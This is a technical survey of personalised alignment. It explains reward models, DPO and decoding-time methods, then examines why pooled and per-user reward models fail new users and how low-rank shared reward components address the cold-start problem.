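# The cold-start problem in personalised alignment: why static reward models struggle to track evolving user intent

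## Reward models, user feedback and the cold-start problem

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that people tend to like better. Developers use these scores to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that people find helpful. Personalised alignment tries to do this for each person, so that two people who type the same question can get different answers. The cold-start problem is that a system needs evidence about a person to score answers for them, and at the start it has none. Later it may have plenty of evidence, but what the person wants may have changed since it was collected.

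Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training a language model receives after pretraining into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer requests, preference fine-tuning fits its answers to what people like, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning trains it on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The reward models discussed here belong to preference fine-tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Such preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, so the evidence for them has to come from people's choices.

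### From comparisons to a score

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so feedback usually comes as comparisons. The classic example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, and the training set covered some 33,000 prompts.

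To get from choices to scores, developers assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

When responses A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73% if its score is 1 higher than B's, and to 95% if it is 3 higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a single score means nothing on its own. A 73% chance could describe one person who wavers between A and B, or a hundred people of whom 73 firmly prefer A and the rest prefer B.

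Training runs the formula backwards. For a prompt x, with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\big(1+\exp(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c))\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as above. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13. At a tie it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer trails by 2 it is 2.13. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it, while its mistakes push hard on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next word.

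The usual measure of a reward model is reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the chosen answer above the other. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% for labellers whose choices the model had trained on and 69.6% for new labellers. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits how accurate the model could be. One company had screened all of these people and given them the same written instructions, so the small drop for new labellers is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for a stranger who had read no instructions.

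The formula does not identify who is choosing. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically pool everybody's comparisons and train a single reward model on them. That model then scores responses for every new user according to the pooled preferences.

### Four ways to use the score

The best-known route is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would drag the language model towards strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is only accurate on text like that in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the original model:

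$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model, the D term measures how much their probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above: the best π multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Solve that for the reward and you get

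$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Both answers in a comparison share the prompt x, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap, so the awkward last term cancels. What remains goes straight into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

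The language model now trains directly on the comparisons. There is still a reward, but it is implicit in how far training has shifted the model's probabilities. Everything the method has learned about people's preferences is stored in the model's weights.

Guided decoding does not change those weights. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing by probability, and the reward model can tilt each choice. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which adds w times the reward of the answer so far to the logarithm of each candidate token's ordinary probability. This is the same exponential tilt as in the derivation of DPO, applied token by token with w in place of 1/β. In practice, the drawback is that the reward model must score unfinished sentences, and in the simple versions it must run once for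 every candidate token. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes newer variants that score all the candidates in one pass.

The crudest method is best-of-N, which draws N complete answers from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The computation required grows with N, and even a perfect scorer would not help if none of the N answers contains what the user wants.

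For personalisation, the important difference between these methods is where they store learned preferences. Reinforcement learning and DPO store them in a large model that is expensive to retrain for each person. Guided decoding and best-of-N use a separate scorer, which can change from user to user while everyone shares one language model. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) argues on similar grounds that fine-tuning scales poorly to a "genuine personalized assistant". But a personal scorer must exist before it can be used, and none of the four methods supplies any evidence about a new user.

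### What makes a reward model static

The loss above ignores when each choice was made, so a choice from January counts as much as one from June. Rafailov and colleagues assume "a static dataset of comparisons", which is the normal set-up. Developers collect choices, fit the model and then freeze it.

Lambert traces the habit to reinforcement learning's origins in control problems, where the reward for a given action in a given state is fixed. But human preferences "constantly drift". They may shift even during one long labelling session, yet training treats each comparison in that session as independent.

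Developers do retrain reward models, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training against it can repeat continuously. But a new round only updates the average labeller's judgement of the newest model's answers. It doesn't help the particular user who liked long explanations in spring and is tired of them by autumn. A personalised reward model, whose score depends on the user, is just as static if it learns from someone's first ten choices and then stops. "Static" here describes a procedure that never revises its estimate of what a user wants after training or after a first round of feedback. The Bradley-Terry formula itself would allow refitting every evening with recent choices weighted more heavily.

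### Preference and intent

Here, a preference is a lasting tendency to favour some kinds of answer over others. Intent is what the user wants from the present request, and it depends on the situation as well as on the user's preferences. For example, a cook who normally likes five-line recipes may choose one that explains every step when making an unfamiliar dish for guests. The cook's intent is to get a detailed answer this time, but the general preference for short ones hasn't changed.

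A comparison records which response the user picked, but not whether the pick reflects a lasting taste or a passing need. A system that treats the choice of a long recipe as a lasting taste will serve long recipes for weeks, but if it treats every such choice as a passing need, it will never detect a real change. This ambiguity is present from the first day of data collection. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and conceded that a labeller's interpretation could differ from the user's intent because the labeller saw only the prompt.

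### Where the term comes from

The term "cold start" comes from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or hotels. In an early and much-cited paper, *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (2002), Schein, Popescul and colleagues used it for items that nobody had rated yet. Recommenders of the time mostly worked by matching people with similar ratings, which doesn't work for a film that has none. Using a data set of 943 people and 1,682 films, the researchers held back every rating of 331 films and tried to predict from the cast lists who would watch or like them. They add in a footnote that new users pose a similar problem, and that a 1997 paper had already used the phrase for a business that knew almost nothing about its customers' preferences.

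Language models change this picture in two ways. The first is that they work with free text. A film catalogue has thousands of entries, and many people rate the same ones. An assistant's "item" is a prompt together with an answer, and Bose and colleagues in *LoRe* count the possible items as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. Even at the low end of their range, 32,000 tokens and a text of 2,048 tokens, that number has more than nine thousand digits, so practically every item is new. The 2002 version of the problem is still less of a worry, because a reward model uses the text itself, much as Schein and colleagues used the cast list, and can score an answer that nobody has seen before. New users become harder to handle, because two people have almost never judged the same pair of answers and the system can't simply match them by their ratings.

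The preferences that matter also change with the task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask for the best way to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, and a patient with no medical background wants simple steps in plain language. Neither will mention this unprompted. In the paper's benchmark, which used language models to simulate users, each task had 20 to 30 criteria on which an answer could suit or annoy someone, and a typical user cared about two to four of them. Which criteria matter to a user also depends on the subject. The same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology.

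### Three kinds of cold start

The obvious cold-start case is a new user, for whom the system has no choices, no conversations and perhaps no description to work from. The system can at least detect this case, because the user's history is empty, and the pooled score is a reasonable stopgap while it learns the user's preferences.

Cold start is less obvious when a known user brings a new kind of task. Someone may have spent a year getting help with code and then ask about a frightening diagnosis. Bose and colleagues note in the questioning paper that cold start returns for users with long histories whenever earlier conversations didn't cover the preferences relevant to a task. Because the history looks rich, a system may carry over the clipped style that suited debugging to a conversation where it is unwelcome.

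The cold-start problem can also return when a known user's preferences change. *The Continuous Cold Start Problem in e-Commerce Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Kamps and colleagues, 2015) describes this at the travel site Booking.com, where customers who used to book youth hostels for road trips later wanted resorts for family holidays. Standard remedies assumed that users warm up and stay warm, but these users "cool down" again. The system has plenty of data on them, but much of it is out of date. If all choices count equally, two hundred old ones will outweigh ten new ones, so a loyal user can be worse off than a newcomer. Early signs of preference drift, a real change in what someone prefers, also look much like noise or a passing intent.

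Bernardi and colleagues distinguished changes in a customer from what they called personas. A customer who books a business hotel in March and a beach hotel in July hasn't changed, and discarding the beach preference in March would be a mistake. For an assistant, this is closer to a switch of task. They also noted that cold start can occur when a system fails to recognise a returning customer who has not logged in or is on another device.

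### The PRISM dataset

To study any of this, researchers need choices that they can trace to individuals, and most public feedback datasets don't provide them. The main exception is PRISM, which many of the methods in later sections use for training or testing. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) presented it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific between 22 November and 22 December 2023. These included samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other regions.

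Participants first filled in a survey in which they gave their background, rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality or creativity, described their values, and wrote a short set of instructions for how an AI model should behave. Then they held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each further turn for the participant to rate.

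The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. Researchers can turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one, so an opening turn with four differently scored answers yields six comparisons.

PRISM shows plenty of disagreement between users. In the US sample, even the most popular model would win an opening turn against three random rivals only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People also differed when they asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, so differences in topic don't fully explain the disagreement. It is harder to tell how much of it reflects stable personal taste, because a slider rating also reflects noise and the particular answer the model happened to give. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important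 in the survey and those they credited for their choices in conversation.

Several design choices limit what a method can prove on this data. Four of the six conversations steered people towards values or controversy, so disagreement is probably more common than in everyday use. The models had instructions to stay within 50 words, which kept length from swaying the ratings but also means that PRISM reveals little about who likes long answers. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. Most important here, each person took part for about 70 minutes. Researchers can simulate a new user by hiding someone's data during training and, to some degree, a new kind of task by hiding one type of conversation. The data doesn't show how anyone changed over months, although Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did bring 530 of the participants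 back two years later.

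## Why pooled and separate per-user reward models both fail a new user

To serve a new user, a developer can score answers with a pooled reward model trained on other people's comparisons, or train a separate reward model on the new user's choices alone. The pooled model fails even with unlimited data from other people, and the separate model fails because one person provides too little data.

### Two groups, one score

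Suppose an assistant can answer a question briefly or at length. 60% of users like the brief answer and pick it nine times in ten. The other 40% like the long one and pick the brief answer only one time in ten. If a developer throws all their comparisons together, the brief answer wins

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

of them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that percentage into a gap between scores:

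$$r(\text{brief}) - r(\text{long}) = \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32$$

A model of any one of these people would have a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in one direction or the other. The pooled gap of 0.32 matches none of them, and because it is positive, the pooled model ranks the brief answer first for everyone.

The pooled model then predicts 58% of choices correctly, while a model given each user's group would predict 90%. The pooled model is right 90% of the time for the majority but only 10% for the minority, which is far worse than guessing at random. A new user has a 40% chance of being in the minority. Collecting more comparisons from the same population doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.58 more precise.

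Training a language model against this score can make things worse by amplifying the small gap between the two answers. Under the exp(r/β) rule behind DPO, an assistant that starts out equally likely to give either answer gives the brief one 58% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. Best-of-N sampling picks the brief answer whenever it is among the samples.

Pooled data alone would give a developer little reason to worry, because it doesn't show whether users differ. If people pick the brief answer 58% of the time overall, every user may be undecided and pick it at that rate, which leaves nothing to personalise. The same 58% would also result if 84% of users didn't care and picked at random because the form made them choose, while the remaining 16% always picked the brief answer.

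Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall percentage choosing each answer, not how much of it comes from lasting disagreement, indecision or indifference. No statistical test on such data can reliably tell these cases apart. Asking the same person twice separates disagreement from indecision. In the two-group population, two people disagree 49% of the time, while one person contradicts their earlier choice only 18% of the time. Among the undecided, both figures are 49%. The gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly, and a "no preference" button shows how many people are indifferent.

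The proof assumes that someone's second choice depends on their taste and not on their memory of the first. A person who just repeats an earlier click would seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Saravanan and colleagues also tested the method only on synthetic data. People do contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison, so this is worth measuring, but the usual datasets don't allow it. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) point to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Its January 2024 data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. PRISM has far more ratings per person, but the ratings are for different answers.

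### Pooling is a vote

When there are only two answers, pooling amounts to majority rule. When there are more, the pooled model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for Bradley-Terry models trained on data with hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer when a random person compares the two.

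The reason lies in what a best fit has to satisfy. If every pair is compared equally often, then for each answer a

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a gets from the population. If they differed, nudging r(a) up or down would lower the loss. Since the left side grows with r(a), an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

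A win counts the same no matter how strongly the voter prefers the winner. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO inherits this rule, using an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The numbers are each type's own reward.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
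| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average. But types A and C each choose it over the short summary 73% of the time and type B chooses it 5% of the time, so it wins 50.3% of those comparisons overall. By symmetry, it also beats the long summary 50.3% of the time. DPO therefore ranks the medium summary first, although only type C likes it best, and only mildly.

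Which answer ranks first can also depend on which answers the developers included. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, there are two equally common types of user. One type gives answers 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. When answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, DPO ranks answer 2 above answer 1. At 4% the order flips, although users' preferences are the same. Answer 1 beats answer 3 57% of the time and answer 2 beats it only 52% of the time, so adding more of answer 3 helps answer 1 more than answer 2.

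No single set of scores can reproduce these percentages. The direct comparison requires answer 1 to lead answer 3 by 0.30, but the two comparisons that go through answer 2 imply a lead of only 0.07. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the scores that best fit the pooled choices, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The scores therefore depend on the mix of sampled answers, and a larger dataset would not remove this problem.

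Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. If 20% of students gain 10 units of utility from hearing about it and the other 80% lose 1 unit to boredom, mentioning it raises utility by 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of the comparisons.

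Pooling isn't always this harmful. The same paper proves that if people differ from the average only by noise, with the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Giving little weight to intense preferences can also be a safeguard, since some of them are for dangerous things. Pooling does harm when people differ systematically about particular answers, which is the case personalisation is meant to address.

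A better voting rule can improve the single model's worst case, but it cannot fit the model to a new user. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward as the taste of a "mythical user" and examines how much average benefit real users lose by it in the worst case. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method loses something. When users are decisive enough to pick the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, the best achievable average can be at least 2.5 times what any given method delivers. Standard reinforcement learning from feedback can do far worse once it also has to stay close to the original model. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats head to head, has the best possible guarantee. But that mix still depends on other people's votes, so new users get the same one whether they prefer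 brief or long answers.

A pooled model can at least flag answers that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. In one version, the text explained 63% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 53% on the harmlessness data, but only 41% on the mixture. On trick prompts, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13%. But a wide range can come from noisy choices as well as real disagreement, and a developer can't tell from it which side a new user is on.

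### Personalized RewardBench

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how much of what people want from an answer is personal. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test for this built from LaMP-QA, a set of questions that comes with each asker's earlier posts and a list of about five points the asker wanted covered. The test uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one using the asker's points and one instructed to avoid them. A reward model passes if it gives the higher score to the answer that covers the points.

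Five annotators rated all 5,660 answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated the ones that fell short. The final preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the asker's points, and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the pairs differ only in this respect. On society questions, for instance, the preferred answers scored 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a reward model could identify the preferred answer in some pairs by ordinary quality alone.

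Even so, none of the 17 off-the-shelf models reached 76% in any subject without information about the asker. Gemini-3-Flash itself, a model from late 2025, did best, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Stronger models have come out since, but the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1% with the asker's points in its prompt, so ability was not the main obstacle.

The models did much better than 50% without knowing anything about the asker, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the overlap between personal wishes and common sense. For example, one asker with a problem at work wanted advice about talking to a supervisor, which a sensible answer would include for almost anyone. Style also explains a little. Simple classifiers given only function words, or features such as sentence length and punctuation, picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. But when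 another model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so they weren't relying heavily on wording.

The benchmark, which tests whether a model can infer unstated wishes, is also easier for a pooled model than the two-group example. Each question belongs to one person, so two users never prefer opposite answers in the same pair, which would force a pooled model to be wrong for one of them.

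Adding information about the user can make reward models less accurate. When Ma and colleagues added up to ten relevant items from the asker's history to the models' prompts, accuracy fell. They attribute this to the models having been trained only on prompts and answers, so that old posts about other things only interfered. When a separately trained model first turned the history into a predicted list of points, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no history at all.

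Across five methods and three subjects, training reward models to use such information raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases for an 8-billion-parameter language model, but in only 5 of 15 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The user's history evidently contains something useful, but including it in a reward model's input is not enough for the model to use it.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers also predicted only loosely how well it chose from a larger set. Ma and colleagues had six of the models choose the best of 16 answers to each question. The model with the lowest pairwise accuracy, which scored below 50% on the arts, made the second-best selections.

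### A separate model for each person

The opposite remedy is to fit a reward model to one person's data alone. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) compared this with pooling on five tasks that involve imitating a particular person's writing: news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. A language model saw a few examples of the person's earlier writing and produced up to 30 candidates, and a reward model picked one. As a stand-in for the person's opinion, Zhang and He used ROUGE, which measures the word overlap between a candidate and what the person actually wrote. Both kinds of reward model learned to predict this overlap, not the outcomes of comparisons.

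To find out why a reward model picks well or badly, they derived a formula for the expected quality U(N) of the chosen answer:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

μ is the quality of an average candidate, σ is the spread in quality among candidates, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. The constant c is √2 in theory, but Zhang and He set it from the results of a perfect selector. Among N random draws, the highest score lies about c√(ln N) standard deviations above the average, and each standard deviation of score corresponds to ρ standard deviations of quality.

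Extra candidates therefore bring quickly diminishing returns, and going from 5 to 30 increases the gain by only 45%. The gain also depends on ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the reward model achieves half the gain of a perfect selector. When ρ is zero, it does no better than picking at random, and when ρ is negative, every extra candidate makes the final choice worse.

An average ρ can hide two different problems, so Zhang and He split it up. Let α be the share of users for whom the correlation is below 0.1, which they call collapse. Let h be the share of requests, among the remaining users, on which the correlation is negative, so that the reward model tends to prefer the worse candidates. Then, across the whole population,

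$$\bar U(N) \approx \bar\mu + (1-\alpha)\big[(1-h)\,\rho_+ - h\,|\rho_-|\big]\,\bar\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the well-ranked and the badly ranked requests. With these four quantities measured for each reward model, the formula predicted the quality of its choices to within 3% on average and 9% at worst.

The pooled model's main problem was bad ranking. On paper titles, its scores ran against true quality on 46% of requests, so its good and bad choices nearly cancelled out and it did no better than picking at random. The separate models had the same problem less often, on 37% of requests. Zhang and He call this "reward hacking", although no model was trained to exploit flaws in its scorer, which is what the term usually means.

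Collapse, where a model gives nearly the same score to every candidate, was the bigger problem for the separate models. On product reviews, it affected 25% of users with separate models and none with pooling. The separate models chose worse answers there, despite a slightly higher average correlation (0.43 against 0.40). Collapse was more common among users whose candidates had all received similar scores during training. When a model can't tell candidates apart, the usual training loss, squared error, favours predicting the average score.

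The factor multiplying $\bar\sigma c\sqrt{\ln N}$ in the formula measures how useful each reward model is for choosing. It equals 1 for a perfect selector.

| Task | Pooled | Separate | Separate, with variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.467 |
| Paper titles | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.307 |
| Abstracts | 0.110 | 0.363 | 0.754 |
| Reddit posts | 0.380 | 0.224 | 0.772 |
| Product reviews | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.757 |

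Neither basic approach is better overall. Pooling did better on reviews and Reddit posts, and separate models did better on the other three tasks. Pooling is not always more stable either, since on headlines it collapsed for a third of users, a larger share than with separate models.

The last column is Zhang and He's fix. Their reward model makes two predictions for each candidate, a score m and a variance v that expresses how far off the score may be. If the true quality is y, the loss is

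$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}$$

A large variance shrinks the penalty for a wrong score, and the log term keeps the model from assigning a large variance to every example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is (m − y)/v, the error divided by the variance. For an error of 0.1, that is 10 when the variance is 0.01 and 2.5 when it is 0.04. Examples that the model can't predict therefore have less effect on its scores, so they are less likely to flatten the scores or teach the model accidental patterns. Another loss term trains the model to order the best candidates correctly.

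With this change, collapse disappeared on all five tasks, and the share of badly ranked requests fell from 25% to 6% on average. The new models closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect selector. The best result was on product reviews, when the language model also saw a written description of the user's style. There, a random pick scored 0.259, the pooled model's choice 0.263, the ordinary separate model's 0.278, the new model's 0.337 and the perfect selector's 0.352.

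The predicted variance explains only part of the improvement. On headlines, where a random pick scored about 0.13, the new loss raised the score from 0.139 to 0.156, and adding the term for ordering the best candidates raised it to 0.179. That term had no effect when Zhang and He added it to squared error. The predicted variance also didn't help in choosing between finished candidates, so it was useful only in training.

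Word overlap is a crude measure of what someone likes, and these users never saw the candidates. The new model also came first on headlines under a measure based on similarity of meaning. When Zhang and He asked general-purpose language models to judge headlines from the user's history or a description of the user, the models' judgments were close to random. Either the judges or the word-overlap measure may be at fault, because a headline can suit someone's style without sharing many words with the one they wrote.

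The bigger limitation for cold start is that Zhang and He used only the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories in each dataset. They acknowledge that they did not study cold start. The headline writers had about 800 articles each on average, and a reward model could train on up to 3,000 scored candidates per person. When they cut each headline writer's training data to a half, the best of 30 candidates scored 0.141 instead of 0.179, and at a tenth it scored 0.130, hardly better than chance. Even a tenth is far more data than a new user has. Ordinary training produced a useless model for a quarter of the most prolific reviewers, so someone with five choices can expect worse.

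### A stable average or a noisy individual estimate

The number of choices a separate model needs to beat pooling depends on how much users disagree and how consistently each user chooses. In the two-group example, one choice is enough. That choice points to the wrong group 10% of the time, while the pooled model assigns the wrong preference to 40% of users. A model based on that choice correctly predicts 82% of the user's later choices, compared with 58% for the pooled model.

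Suppose that 90% of users prefer the brief answer and 10% the long one, and that each user picks the answer they prefer only 70% of the time. A pooled model that always predicts the brief answer is wrong about the preferences of 10% of users and correctly predicts 66% of choices. Relying on a single choice from each user gets their preference wrong 30% of the time and correctly predicts only 58% of their later choices. Relying on the majority of a user's choices takes nine choices to match the pooled model, and no amount of data would raise accuracy above 70%. This example involves one simple preference, but real users have several, and most comparisons reveal little about any particular one.

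Recent evidence suggests that ordinary feedback looks more like this second population. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with a shared part and a correction for each user. On synthetic users with strongly opposed tastes, a shared reward predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91%. On PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real people's choices, the corrections did not reliably improve predictions.

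The method can find strong preferences with this little data, because it found an artificial one that the researchers planted in PRISM. It could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that its representation of the text doesn't capture. Zhang and He's users were much easier to personalise for, because each had hundreds of texts and the target was their own writing.

Eldagla and colleagues also tried the method on 60 unseen users from Community Alignment. After five comparisons from each user, predictions were 1.2 percentage points less accurate with the personal corrections than with the shared part alone. The loss shrank towards zero with more comparisons, but even with 50 per user the corrections did not improve accuracy.

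## Shared reward components with a small set of weights for each user

There is a middle course between pooling and separate models. Other people's choices can show which tastes exist, and a new user's own choices then only have to show which of those tastes this person has. That takes far less data, as the two-group population makes clear. Before a new user has chosen anything, the probability that they belong to the 40% who like long answers is 0.40. People in that group pick the long answer nine times in ten, and everyone else picks it one time in ten. After one choice of the long answer, the probability is therefore

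$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = 0.86$$

A second long choice raises it to 0.98.

If we didn't know there were two groups, we could learn almost nothing from the same choices. A typical reward model represents a prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers, and an unconstrained personal reward has a weight for each. Ten comparisons constrain at most ten combinations of those weights. That leaves at least 4,086 independent ways to change the weights without changing any of the ten predictions, and many of those changes would reverse the prediction for an eleventh pair.

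Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the groups, so the methods below all need training data that records who made each choice, with several choices from each person.

### Learning the components from many users

*LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modelling, takes its idea from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, in which every cell holds the reward that the user gets from the item. The table has low rank if every row is a mixture of the same few rows. A film site can store those few rows outright. An assistant can't, because practically every answer is new, so Bose and colleagues replaced the stored rows with functions that compute a score from the text. The reward for user u is

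$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{R}(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b}\,R_b(x,y)$$

Here R_1 to R_B are the component rewards, which all users share, and the w's are the user's own weights. No weight may be negative, and each user's weights sum to 1.

To build this, Bose and colleagues started from a published reward model and left it unchanged. It turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a matrix with B rows turns those into B scores. Training adjusts the matrix and everyone's weights together to make this loss small:

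$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{n_u} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)} \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-\mathbf{w}_u \cdot [\mathbf{R}(x,y_c)-\mathbf{R}(x,y_r)]\big)\Big)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a personal reward. Dividing by n_u, the number of comparisons from user u, keeps users with many comparisons from dominating. The researchers used validation to choose B, the number of components, from values between 2 and 50. With five components and 643 users, the model has 20,480 shared parameters and 3,215 personal ones. When a new user arrives, the shared matrix stays fixed and the system fits only that user's B weights.

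Suppose that there are two components, which happen to measure concision and depth. (Nobody names them in advance, and learned components need not match any word.) One answer scores 1.0 for concision and 0.2 for depth, and another scores 0.3 and 1.0. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are

$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.44$$

The gap of 0.40 gives the first answer a 60% chance of being chosen. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.36 and 0.86, so the first answer has a 38% chance.

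This pair would be a poor test of a new user's preferences. If the user is equally likely to resemble either of these two people, choosing the first answer raises the probability that they are the concise type only from 50% to 61%. With component scores five times as large, the same choice would raise it to 92%. So even with a small number of weights, a few choices may not be enough unless they are between answers whose component scores differ widely.

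Because the reward is a weighted sum, a new user doesn't need a newly trained language model. Bose and colleagues point to earlier work that trains one model per component and combines the models when generating an answer, using any set of weights.

### Why the components are hard to learn

The loss depends only on the product of weights and component scores. Doubling every user's weights and halving every component score therefore leaves all predictions unchanged. So do many other changes, such as replacing two components with two different blends of them and adjusting the weights to match. When the weights and component scores are learned together, the loss also has many local minima where training can get stuck.

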